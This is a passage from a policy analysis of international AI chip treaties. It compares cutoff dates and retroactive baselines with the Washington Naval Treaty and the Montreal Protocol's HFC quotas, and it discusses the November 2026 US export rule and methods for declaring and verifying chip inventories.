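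If the date is announced in advance, nobody has to keep a secret, legislatures can debate the date openly, and owners can finish most of what they have started. But chips still in production then become exempt too. A chip takes about 16 weeks to get from finished die to shipment, so with six months' notice, nearly every chip already on a production line would reach its buyer before the cutoff.

### The Washington Naval Conference

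The best historical test of an immediate date is the conference that produced the Washington Naval Treaty. After the First World War, the United States and Japan were building many capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), and Britain was planning more. On 8 July 1921 the American government asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference on limiting arms. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, kept his plan secret until the opening session on 12 November.

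In the speech, printed with the plan in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Hughes argued that governments couldn't regulate a building race while it continued and that the only adequate solution was "to end it now". He proposed at least ten years without new capital ships. The United States would scrap all fifteen that it was building, although it had spent over $330 million on them and some were more than 80 percent complete. Japan would give up seven new ships, including two for which it had only assembled material. Britain would give up four, and all three countries would also scrap older ships.

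Hughes didn't need a cutoff date for capital ships, because the plan named every one that each navy could keep. For cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers, it let navies finish any vessel whose keel they had laid by 11 November, the day before the speech, so a keel laid in response to the speech would not qualify.

The conference later dropped the limits on the total number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. But the treaty kept the date of the speech in its rules for aircraft carriers. It lets a navy replace carriers "in existence or building on November 12, 1921" at any age, within its total limit, according to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

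#### The dispute over the Mutsu

Hughes's plan listed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as "launched", meaning afloat but unfinished, and marked it for scrapping. The Japanese delegation replied that the navy had commissioned the ship a few weeks before the conference. Scrapping it would also have been very unpopular in Japan, because schoolchildren had donated much of the money for it, according to Naval Gazing.

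Historians still differ in whether they describe the *Mutsu* as finished when the conference opened. Naval Gazing calls it completed, while Navy General Board, another naval history site, counts it among the ships still under construction. Both descriptions may be defensible, since a navy can formally commission a ship before workers have finished everything on board. The timing would also fit a rush by Japan to finish the ship after the July invitation, but neither account includes evidence of one.

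Talks were deadlocked by 30 November. Hughes then met privately with Arthur Balfour of Britain and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo of Japan, and told them that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build too. Hughes wanted to finish two American ships. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable and asked for two very large new ships. The next day he accepted a limit of 35,000 tons each.

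An official statement printed in the Press Association's *Smaller Navies* named the American ships as the *Colorado* and the *Washington*, both about 90 percent complete. According to Navy General Board, Hughes later replaced the *Washington* with the *West Virginia* because the United States had spent more money on the latter.

By the treaty's figures, the five ships added to Hughes's plan came to about 169,000 tons:

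33,800 (*Mutsu*) + 65,200 (two American ships) + 70,000 (two British ships) = 169,000.

That is five times the tonnage of the *Mutsu*. In return, the United States agreed to scrap two more old battleships, Britain agreed to scrap four more, and Japan gave up the old *Settsu*, which Hughes would have let it keep. The countries kept roughly the balance of power they wanted, but with more modern ships.

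Treaty drafters can expect similar arguments about data centres. If a treaty exempts "completed" facilities, an owner can claim that a half-empty building is complete. Once one country wins an exception for a facility that missed the cutoff, its rivals will want exceptions too.

#### How far secrecy worked

The plan prevented a rush after the speech. No navy could add a ship to the list by laying a new keel, and the only ships built from scratch among the five were the two that Britain won by bargaining.

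But it couldn't prevent preparations before the speech. Navy General Board reports that Britain formalised orders for four battle cruisers a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to bargain with, and that the British Treasury had no intention of paying for them. The American plan nevertheless counted them as 172,000 tons of British reductions, nearly 30 percent of the tonnage it asked Britain to give up. A government could likewise have its companies order a million AI chips before talks and then offer to cancel them as a concession. Drafters can discourage this by giving no credit for cancelled orders.

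Hughes's secret was also easier to keep than a chip treaty's cutoff date would be. He was hiding one government's opening offer from the others, so only a small American group needed to know it. The conference doesn't show that several governments can agree on a date and keep it from their own companies.

Battleships are also slow to build. The treaty was ready for signature 86 days after the speech, far too soon for anyone to build a capital ship from scratch. At the pace projected for early 2027, chip makers would deliver about 14 million H100-equivalents in that time.

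The treaty also let each country convert up to two capital ships, finished or not, into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. A chip treaty could similarly let owners finish a data centre if they use it only for permitted work, such as running old models. Owners would recover some of their money, but they would also have a finished data centre if the treaty collapsed, just as the United States and Japan had useful carriers in the Second World War.

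### How negotiation and ratification give notice

The announcement of a treaty is rarely a single event. Buyers can learn of a possible limit from an invitation to talks, an opening proposal, a signing or a vote in a legislature. An "immediate" date could mean the date of any of these, and which one negotiators choose matters a great deal.

The Washington treaty took about three months from proposal to signature. The US Senate approved it on 29 March 1922, but it didn't come into force until the countries deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, which was 21 months after Hughes's speech. The table applies the same calendar to talks that open on 1 January 2027, using the earlier projection of chip deliveries without a rush.

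| Cutoff date | Time since talks opened | H100-equivalents delivered by then |
|---|---|---|
| Opening proposal | None | 53 million |
| Signature | 3 months | 67 million |
| Entry into force | 21 months | About 270 million |

Even if power shortages kept the last figure lower, a cutoff on the day a treaty enters into force could exempt several times as many chips as one on the day talks open. Keeping the date of entry into force secret would help little, since everyone could see ratification coming.

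Governments could instead announce on the first day of talks that chips installed from then on will get no exemption. This would be easy for them to do. Companies could still buy chips, at their own risk, for the profits they expected to make before the treaty took effect.

But buyers have to believe that governments will stick to that date, which becomes harder the longer talks last. If the treaty came into force three months after the opening, about a fifth of all delivered chips would be too new for the exemption, rising to about four fifths after 21 months. A government that had promised to restrict four fifths of the world's AI chips would face strong pressure to move the cutoff later, and buyers who foresaw this would keep stockpiling. The *Mutsu* shows that even one popular late arrival can win an exception, and there could be millions of late chips, many already serving customers.

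Governments can shorten the wait by agreeing to apply the limit provisionally before the treaty enters into force, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar without a formal agreement. Both said they would respect the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit from 1976, although the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990. A provisional limit on chips would still need national laws or orders that bind private companies.

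### A date fixed in secret

Keeping the date secret weakens a rush only if buyers think they may already have missed it. Suppose buyers know that talks will last from January to December and that negotiators have secretly chosen the last day of one of those months as the cutoff. Buyers treat each month as equally likely. A chip running by the end of January is certain to qualify. The chance falls to 8 in 12 for a chip running by the end of May, and to 7 in 12 for one running by the end of June. Buyers therefore have a reason to rush in January instead of December.

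The buyer's rule given earlier shows when this would pay. Suppose exemption adds $60,000 to a chip's value, failing to qualify costs $15,000, buying early costs $6,000 and there is a 20 percent chance of a treaty. The buyer needs a chance of qualifying, e, that satisfies

0.2 × [60,000e − 15,000(1 − e)] > 6,000.

Buying early pays only if e exceeds 60 percent, which it does until the end of May. If the chance of a treaty rises to 50 percent, the threshold falls to 36 percent, and buying early pays until the end of August.

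Now suppose buyers see an even chance that the secret date fell before the talks began. Each chip's chance of qualifying then halves, to 50 percent even for one running by the end of January, so at 20 percent odds of a treaty, buying early never pays. At 50 percent odds, it still pays until the end of April. A secret date therefore deters early buying less as a treaty becomes more likely.

A bigger problem is that the negotiators would know the date. A negotiator who knows that the cutoff is 15 January can tell a state-owned company to finish installing its chips by then. Each government might suspect the other of doing so, and neither could easily prove it. Secrecy would then restrain private buyers without inside information, but not the governments with the most to gain from a larger exempt stock.

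Suppliers don't need to know the date in advance, although a surge of urgent orders from companies close to one government could reveal it. Legislatures can't approve a treaty without seeing its terms, so governments would have to disclose the date by the time they sign it, or soon after.

On the day of signature, negotiators could draw the cutoff date by lot from the previous two years, so that no official could leak it beforehand. But governments might refuse to leave something so important to chance. China's share of the world's AI chips fell by more than half between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, so the date drawn could greatly change a country's relative position.

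### The American chip rule of November 2026

The US export rule on AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 came close to an immediate date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, so exporters had about four days' notice. By contrast, in January 2025 the government gave companies four months to comply with an earlier chip rule, which it never enforced.

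Many companies had expected something like it for much longer. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited". Another law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes some of the rule's changes as generally anticipated and others as unexpected. So although the government kept the formal notice short, it couldn't stop companies from preparing for the changes they expected.

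The rule treats chips differently depending on where they are and what they do:

- **Chips not yet shipped.** Exporters need a licence at once for the sales the rule covers.
- **Chips on the way.** A savings clause gives qualifying shipments 30 days, subject to conditions.
- **Data centres already serving Chinese companies.** If they supply a significant amount of computing power, they have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.
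- **Data centres that start serving Chinese companies later.** They need a licence when their use changes, even if their chips arrived before the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the 90 days only to data centres that were already providing this service before the rule was published. This is narrower than Johnson's early news report suggested, which described the 90 days as time for companies with sales under way. Data centres that fail to get a licence "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is to their supply of new chips.

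A "significant" amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance in one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media.

A thirty-day savings clause can't add much new production, because thirty days is long enough to finish a delivery but too short to make a chip. The January 2025 rule protected only goods already "en route aboard a carrier", according to the legal news site JD Supra, but exporters could still load finished chips onto planes during the four days before it took effect. A treaty could close this gap by protecting only goods that were already en route in the hour before its announcement.

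The review of later changes in use is probably the most valuable part for a treaty drafter, because it means a company can't gain a permanent right to serve Chinese customers merely by installing chips early. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that other American guidance from 2026 told legitimate data-centre operators they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". Owners can't count on permission worded this way to last, which makes stockpiling chips less attractive.

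A single agency can issue a rule that takes effect immediately and collect public comments afterwards. Treaty parties would have to issue matching national rules on the same day, and a government that moved first would hold back its own companies while its rival's companies kept buying. In October 2023 the United States cut a notice period from 30 days to about a week on its own authority, which no treaty party could do.

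### Proving that a chip qualified in time

An immediate cutoff would catch the most chips between manufacture and operation, so the treaty has to say how far along a chip must be to be exempt. By the earlier projection, about 42 million H100-equivalents will be running at the end of 2026. Another 11 million will have been delivered but won't be running yet, and about 18 million more will be at least finished dies.

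| Stage reached by the cutoff | Usual evidence | How a buyer could cheat | H100-equivalents covered at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for | Contract and bank transfer | Pay a friendly supplier and take a refund later | No upper limit |
| Shipped | Transport and customs papers | Send chips to a warehouse with no real user | Slightly over 53 million |
| Delivered | Serial numbers checked on site | Show inspectors the same chips at two sites | 53 million |
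| Powered on | Electricity records and a timed computation | Share one power supply among several sets of chips | 42 million |

Payment is the easiest stage to fake, because two cooperating companies can produce all the evidence themselves. Shipping papers are harder to forge because they involve carriers and customs offices, but a real shipment can still go to a buyer with nowhere to install the chips. Checking serial numbers shows that the chips exist and where they are.

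Power is the hardest stage to fake if inspectors test all the chips at once. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 80 megawatts. A company with 40 megawatts could run half of them on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, and claim that all 100,000 work. It would fail a test that required all 100,000 to run a computation at the same time.

Electricity records from before the announcement are also useful, because a company can't change how much power it has already used. They are weaker evidence where the government owns the electricity supplier and could alter its records. They also show only how much power a building used, so a company could swap old chips for new ones undetected after the cutoff unless the treaty also required a record of serial numbers.

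A strict power test would be hard on a company that bought chips in good faith and is waiting for a grid connection. The treaty can protect that company's property without giving it the full exemption. Borrowing from the American rule, a clause could work like this:

1. A chip qualifies for the full exemption if it was in a named building at the cutoff and running at the same time as every other chip claimed there. The owner must provide electricity records for the previous 30 days.
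2. A chip that a carrier had already collected may complete its journey within 30 days, but only to the buyer named in the original papers.
3. Owners may keep chips that had arrived or were on the way but weren't running. They may use them only for work that the treaty allows on non-exempt chips.
4. Chips that buyers had only ordered or paid for get no exemption, and buyers may cancel those contracts without penalty.
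5. A data centre whose existing service becomes restricted has 90 days to apply for permission to continue. The permission covers that service and ends if the use changes.

The clause also needs a rule for parts. Hughes's plan barred navies from making hull sections, engines or guns for a replacement ship before they had authorised the ship. Without a similar rule, a company could assemble new chips from stockpiled parts and present them as repairs to an exempt data centre.

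## Setting a baseline in the past

Negotiators who can't keep a cutoff date secret can use a retroactive baseline, which sets the cutoff at a date that has already passed. Suppose governments sign a chip treaty in December 2027 and give each country an allowance equal to the number of AI chips it had running at the end of 2025. Chips bought in 2026 or 2027 would not be exempt and would not raise a country's allowance.

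A company that had 100,000 chips on the baseline date gets an allowance of 100,000, whether or not it buys another 20,000 in late 2027. It may still buy chips that will pay for themselves before the treaty starts, but the treaty gives it no extra reason to.

The past date has to apply to exemptions as well as allowances. Europe and the United States also based their HFC allowances on past years, but buyers still rushed to buy because they could keep using any gas already in stock.

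Buyers also have to believe that the date will hold. In the buyer's rule, e is now the chance that governments give way and move the date late enough to cover a new chip. In the earlier example of a secret date, exemption added $60,000 to a chip's value, failing to qualify cost $15,000 and buying early cost $6,000. With a 20 percent chance of a treaty, buying early paid only if e was above 60 percent. Once the treaty is certain, the condition becomes

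60,000e − 15,000(1 − e) > 6,000,

and e only has to exceed 28 percent. Hints that the date might move therefore do the most damage just before the treaty takes effect.

### The 1986 baseline

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limited each developed country's yearly consumption of the main CFCs to "its calculated level of consumption in 1986", starting in July 1989. The "calculated level" weights each gas by how much it damages the ozone layer. The limit was then to fall to 80 percent of the 1986 level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998.

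The talks opened in December 1986, so the baseline year was almost over before any company could react to them. But the choice of year was still in dispute the following spring. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), which covers the April session, shows the United States and the European Community supporting a freeze at 1986 levels. The Soviet Union had proposed referring to years after the treaty entered into force instead of naming a year. That would have let every country raise its own baseline until at least 1989. The draft text from that session still had "1986" in square brackets, which usually means negotiators haven't agreed.

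The final treaty kept 1986 but made a concession for unfinished factories. Historians generally describe it as a concession to the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan ran to the end of 1990. Under Article 2, paragraph 6, a developed country could add a new factory's output to its 1986 production if the factory met these conditions:

- It was "under construction, or contracted for, prior to 16 September 1987", the day of signature.
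- It was "provided for in national legislation prior to 1 January 1987".
- Builders completed it by 31 December 1990.
- Its output didn't raise the country's yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The country also had to notify the treaty's secretariat by the time it added the output.

The contract condition would have been easy to exploit by itself, since a company could have signed a contract in August 1987. The legislation condition prevented this, because a factory contracted that month counted only if national law had provided for it before 1987.

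A chip treaty could copy this structure. A data centre under construction at signature would count toward the baseline only if a building permit or grid agreement from before the baseline date listed it and its planned power supply. Its owner would have to finish it within a year, and the treaty would cap each country's total for such additions. The cap matters because companies announce far more data centres than they build.

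### A baseline in the future

The same treaty let developing countries delay the limits by ten years. Their baseline was their average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country below 0.3 kilograms could therefore raise its later allowance, up to that ceiling, by using more CFCs in those years.

In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs and again gave developing countries a baseline in the future, this time without a per-person ceiling. The table uses the consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

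| Limit and group | Agreed | Baseline years | Could later purchases raise the allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, developed countries | 1987 | 1986 | No, apart from qualifying factories |
| CFCs, developing countries | 1987 | 1995–1997 | Yes, up to 0.3 kilograms per person |
| HFCs, developed countries | 2016 | 2011–2013 | No |
| HFCs, most developing countries | 2016 | 2020–2022 | Yes |
| HFCs, a group including India and Pakistan | 2016 | 2024–2026 | Yes |

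Developing countries had a good reason to want later years. Many were still switching to HFCs from HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), an older family of gases that damages the ozone layer. A baseline of 2011–2013 would have given them small HFC allowances just as they needed more. But the later baseline also meant that Chinese chemical companies knew more than three years ahead which years would count.

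In 2019, Chinese producers added capacity to make 170,000 tonnes a year of three common HFCs, and some sped up construction to be ready for the baseline period, according to the trade magazine China Chemical Reporter. The added capacity equals about a fifth of China's HFC production quota for 2026, which is 797,845 tonnes according to the appliance industry site CHEAA.

Companies then competed for market share even when it cost them most of their profit. SMM's *Air conditioning start-up in peak season* (2021) reports that Juhua, one of the largest producers, raised its refrigerant output by more than 20 percent in 2020 while its profit fell by 87 to 90 percent. Its rival Sanmei cut output by 6 percent over the first three quarters, and its profit fell by about 60 percent. Investors generally preferred Juhua's strategy because they expected market share in 2020–2022 to determine future quotas.

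They were right about the quotas. China's draft plan for 2024, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, calculates a producer's quota for most HFCs as

(output in 2020 + output in 2021 + output in 2022) ÷ 3.

Suppose a company loses 1,000 yuan on every extra tonne it makes. Making one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years costs it 3,000 yuan and raises its yearly quota by one tonne. If China later cuts all quotas in line with the treaty, that extra quota shrinks to 0.9 tonnes in 2029, 0.7 in 2035 and 0.5 in 2040. From 2024 through 2044, it adds up to 16.4 tonnes of permitted output. Ignoring interest, the company makes money overall if the limit raises its profit by more than 3,000 ÷ 16.4 = 183 yuan a tonne. One common HFC sold for about 12,500 yuan a tonne in March 2021, so a price rise of 1.5 percent would be enough. HFC prices rose steadily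 in 2024 and 2025, after the limit began.

On 28 December 2021, the Chinese government published a circular that banned new or expanded factories for five HFCs from 1 January 2022. According to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*, the ban exempted projects if officials had already approved their environmental assessments. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reports that the five gases made up more than 75 percent of China's HFC production.

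The circular gave companies four days' notice, which was too short to get a new project approved. But two of the three baseline years were already over, and producers with spare capacity could still raise output at existing factories in 2022. The draft quota plan was stricter about late factories, because any that started up after 2022 could get a quota only if an existing producer gave up some of its own.

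### How much of China's limit came from racing

The resulting limit on China's own HFC use was loose. The draft plan sets it at 904 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while China used 769.4 million in 2023, about 85 percent of the limit. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* cites these figures as evidence that the baseline leaves too much room for growth. The campaign group calculates that even after the first cut, in 2029, China could use 45.2 million tonnes more than it did in 2023.

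It would be easy to blame racing for the gap, but the formula explains it without any racing. A developing country's HFC baseline is its average use in the baseline years plus 65 percent of its earlier HCFC baseline. In 2009 and 2010, the years that set the HCFC baseline, China used roughly 200,000 tonnes a year of HCFC-22, the most common of those gases. The treaty counts each tonne as 1,810 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so HCFC-22 alone added about

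200,000 × 1,810 × 0.65 = 235 million tonnes.

China's consumption in 2023 was only 135 million tonnes below its limit. Without the HCFC-22 addition, the limit would have been at most 669 million tonnes, well below what the country used that year.

The arithmetic doesn't rule out racing either. Consumption in 2023 may have been unusually high, since companies had a reason to stock up before the limit started, and the pandemic may have reduced demand in the baseline years. If racing raised domestic use by a tenth in all three years, it added about 61 million tonnes to the limit, roughly a quarter of what HCFC-22 added. Producers also exported about half of what they made, and exports count toward the separate limit on production, so racing may have raised that limit more.

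Companies' behavior is therefore the best evidence of racing. They hurried to finish factories before the baseline years, and at least one large producer expanded as its profit collapsed. The loose limit is evidence of a different risk, that negotiators can allow companies more through the formula they choose than companies gain by rushing.

### Choosing a past date for chips

A retroactive baseline was fairly mild for CFCs, because world output was growing by only a few percent a year. The stock of AI chips grows much faster. If it doubles every year, a baseline one year old covers half of the current stock, and one two years old covers a quarter. In general, the share covered is

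1 ÷ g^t,

where g is the yearly growth factor and t is the baseline's age in years.

The actual growth has been faster than doubling. This table uses the earlier estimates and projections, without any rush.

| Baseline date | Stock then (H100-equivalents) | Share of stock at end of 2026 | Share of stock at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| End of 2024 | 7 million | 13 percent | 5 percent |
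| End of 2025 | 20 million | 38 percent | 15 percent |
| End of 2026 | 53 million | 100 percent | 39 percent |

If a treaty signed at the end of 2027 exempted only chips installed by the end of 2025, 85 percent of the world's AI chips would not be exempt. Few governments would accept that, and buyers who expected a later cutoff would have a reason to keep buying.

Negotiators can avoid this by setting each country's allowance at a multiple of its past baseline. The multiplier sets the total, and each country's share of it stays the same as on the baseline date. Suppose country A had 15 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and country B had 5 million. A year later A has 37 million and B has 16 million. If the treaty allows 2.65 times the 2025 baseline, the total is still 53 million, but A may have 39.75 million and B 13.25 million. B has to switch off 2.75 million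 H100-equivalents because its stock grew by a larger proportion than A's after the baseline date.

Negotiators can bring back a reason to rush if they choose the multiplier to match the stock on the day of signature. Every chip A adds then raises the world total by one and A's allowance by 0.75. A company with 1 percent of the baseline would gain almost nothing this way, but a country with most of the world's chips would gain a lot. Fixing the multiplier when talks open removes that reward.

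The baseline also has to be a date for which usable records exist. The end of 2025 is a reasonable candidate because the largest chip designers and buyers published audited accounts for that year before there were any talks on a chip treaty, and nobody can easily rewrite those accounts to suit a baseline. But the accounts list sales and spending, and usually not the country where a chip ended up. Public sales records from before 2024 are even less complete.

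A government has a reason to exaggerate its past figures if it reports them after learning how they will be used. The Montreal Protocol had the same problem, and it accepted "the best possible estimates" from countries that had no data for 1986. China was stricter with its own companies. Its environment ministry gave production quotas only to companies whose output in the baseline years it had verified, and import quotas depended on customs records. A chip treaty could similarly accept a country's figure only to the extent that records from chip makers or customs offices support it. China could then count smuggled chips only if it admitted having them and showed where they came from.

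### Chips bought lawfully since the baseline

With a baseline at the end of 2025, about 33 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 would be too new to be exempt. Their owners broke no rule when they bought the chips, and most had no warning of a treaty. They will argue that the baseline is retroactive law.

The objection to retroactive rules is strongest against punishment, because most legal systems forbid governments to punish someone for an act that was legal at the time. But a past baseline isn't a punishment for buying a chip in 2026. It uses a past fact to determine what owners may do after the treaty starts, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFC production. A limit on later use is also consistent with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty by default doesn't bind countries for what they did before it entered into force.

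Owners have a better case when they claim compensation for lost property. In the United States, the success of that claim may depend on whether they keep the chips. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the government owed no compensation to dealers it had banned from selling eagle feathers, even those obtained legally before the ban, partly because the dealers could still keep the feathers or charge people to see them. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government had to pay when it took farmers' raisins. So a treaty that lets owners keep their newer chips for permitted work is easier to defend than one that confiscates them. Other countries have different rules, and foreign investors may be able to claim compensation under investment treaties.

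American courts also consider what an owner could reasonably have expected at the time of purchase, which supports treating chips bought before the announcement better than chips bought after it. Suppose governments announce the 2025 baseline on 1 January 2027. They could let owners keep full use of chips installed in 2026 until the end of 2028, but give no grace period to chips installed after the announcement. The $30,000 chip in the earlier example brought in $12,000 a year after running costs. If installed in mid-2026, it would earn back its price by the end of 2028 (2.5 × $12,000 = $30,000).

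This grace period wouldn't reward a rush, because nobody could qualify for it after hearing the announcement. But it would reduce safety, since chips from 2026 would stay available until 2029 for work that the treaty otherwise restricts. Governments that consider the danger urgent might prefer to compensate owners and restrict the chips at once. That would be very expensive, because chips from 2026 would make up more than half of the world's stock at the start of 2027.

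### Whether a past date freezes a lead

Any baseline gives the most to whoever had the most on the chosen date. Developing countries objected to the CFC limits for this reason. According to UNEP, Argentina's representative argued in April 1987 that industrialised countries used several times as much per person as developing countries and had caused more than 80 percent of the pollution, so restricting both groups equally would be unfair.

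A similar objection has blocked a nuclear treaty for decades. The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would ban countries from producing more fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) for nuclear weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed to start talks but left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. India and most of the other nuclear-armed states wanted the treaty to exempt their stocks.

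Pakistan objected that such a treaty would make India's advantage permanent. It pointed to India's larger stock of weapons-usable material and to a 2008 decision by nuclear exporters to let India import uranium for civilian reactors, which would free India's own uranium for weapons. Pakistan wanted the treaty to cover past production too and to narrow the gap. The Conference decides by consensus, so Pakistan was able to stop the talks from starting even after the Conference included them in its 2009 programme of work.

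Meanwhile, production continued. Pakistan started up several new reactors that make plutonium for weapons, and critics say it was delaying the treaty to catch up. Whatever its motive, the dispute over what each country could keep gave every country more time to build more. A similar delay would be a much bigger problem for a chip treaty, because plutonium stocks grow slowly while the stock of AI chips has been more than doubling each year.

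One reply is that a lead in chips doesn't last as long as a lead in plutonium, which remains usable in weapons for many decades. Most AI chips wear out within several years, so the advantage fades if the treaty exempts only particular chips and doesn't let owners replace them. If the treaty gives each country a lasting allowance, Pakistan's objection applies in full.

Governments could also negotiate a ratio without basing it on past holdings. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States, Britain and Japan capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3. Once a ratio is fixed, buying another chip doesn't change a country's share. But countries may rush to strengthen their position before they agree on the ratio, and a country that gets less than it wanted may come to resent it. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and received 60 percent. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave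 the treaty.

Another option is to reserve room for late starters. The Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person let developing countries expand while limiting their incentive to race. China's draft HFC plan raised the total import quota by 20 percent and reserved the increase for companies that had imported nothing in the baseline years. A chip treaty could similarly reserve part of its total for countries that had few chips on the baseline date.

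A ceiling per person needs more care with chips than with refrigerants. Two H100-equivalents per 1,000 people is less than a third of the projected world average at the end of 2026, but it would allow India, with about 1.45 billion people, to install 2.9 million. At full speed, that many could perform 10^24 operations, the draft agreement's limit for a training run, in about six minutes. It would be safer to guarantee late starters a share of computing time for permitted work in data centres that inspectors already monitor. Late starters could then use more AI without adding to the world's stock of chips.

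## Declaring and checking the inventory of existing chips

A cutoff date or baseline works only if negotiators can establish which chips existed on that date. A chip's appearance doesn't show when it was first switched on, so someone has to record which chips were running, and where, close to the cutoff. The declared inventory is a party's formal record of its chips and their locations, which other parties can check. Older arms treaties also relied on lists. Scher and colleagues point out that the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty listed their capital ships with their tonnage, and that the START treaty came with a classified exchange of the coordinates of strategic weapons.

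### What the list contains

The company that owns the chips would normally fill in the list. If it rents space in another company's building, the building's operator can file a list too, and the national authority can compare the two. The authority then combines all the lists into one and sends it to the treaty's inspectors.

| Entry | Why the treaty needs it | What inspectors can compare it with |
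|---|---|---|
| Chip type | To convert chips into H100-equivalents | The maker's specifications |
| Quantity | To calculate an exemption or allowance | Sales records and a count on site |
| Serial number, where available | To catch chips that appear twice or that someone swaps later | The maker's production records |
| Location | To know where to inspect | Visits and satellite images |
| Owner | To know whose total the chip belongs to | Contracts and company registers |
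| Date powered on | To show that the chip met the cutoff | Electricity records |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposed that makers add a physical identifier to new chips during production. For chips already installed, inspectors may have to rely on server serial numbers, and each server usually holds several chips.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives parties 120 days to list their clusters, but their timetable allows up to two years to find all clusters with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Parties to a treaty with a strict deadline should therefore expect to find some small clusters late, and the treaty needs a rule for them.

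### A worked example

Suppose a company declares 90,000 H100s on the cutoff date, 60,000 at site A and 30,000 at site B. The national authority asks Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips for their sales records. It needs both because Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, according to Epoch AI, so the final owner may not appear in Nvidia's records.

| | H100s |
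|---|---|
| Shipped to the company by the cutoff | 104,000 |
| Resold, with a matching entry on the buyer's list | −3,000 |
| Scrapped, with certificates | −2,000 |
| Still on the way | −4,000 |
| Should be in the company's buildings | 95,000 |
| Declared | 90,000 |
| Unexplained | 5,000 |

Electricity records can help inspectors decide where to look. A data centre needs about 1 kilowatt for each H100 at full load. If site A drew 60 megawatts, as expected, but site B drew 35 instead of 30, inspectors would go to site B and count the chips. If they found 34,800, the 200 still unaccounted for could be due to a clerical error or theft.

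Power use is only a rough guide, because newer chips do more work per watt. An outsider who doesn't know which chips are in a building has to assume a typical mix. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes doing this for OpenAI, using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. At the efficiency assumed earlier for 2026 chips, the extra 5 megawatts at site B could have powered more than 6,000 H100-equivalents.

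A gap of 5,000 chips matters even beside 90,000, because 5,000 H100s could reach the draft agreement's training limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two days.

The draft gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's question about its conduct and five days to answer it. If the answer isn't good enough, the Executive Council can approve an inspection, and if the Council finds a violation, it can require the party to give up hardware. Drafters also need a rule for counting chips during a dispute, and the safest is to use whichever figure is worse for the owner. If declared chips earn an allowance, the company in the example gets credit for 90,000, but if they bring restrictions, the treaty treats it as having 95,000 until it shows where the other 5,000 went.

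A similar comparison has raised questions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that Singapore and the United States are investigating. Megaspeed rejects the allegations, and Nvidia reportedly found no evidence that chips had gone to forbidden buyers, according to a news item on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. Some of the missing 50,000 could have been in storage or in transit, so inspectors can use a mismatch like this to decide what to ask, but not as proof of cheating.

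### Overstating and understating

Owners will tend to misreport their chips in different ways depending on what the list is for. If they receive an allowance for declared chips, they gain by listing broken chips as working or by borrowing chips for the day of the inspection. If declaring chips brings restrictions, they gain by leaving some out or by falsely claiming to have scrapped or exported them.

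Inspectors can catch overstatement cheaply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest visiting each declared data centre and looking for a random sample of the chips on its list. If 5 percent of the entries are false, the chance of finding at least one false entry in n checks is

1 − 0.95^n.

If 5 percent of the entries in a declared chip inventory are false, inspectors who check 59 entries at random have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, however long the list is. If only 1 percent are false, they need 299 checks for the same chance.

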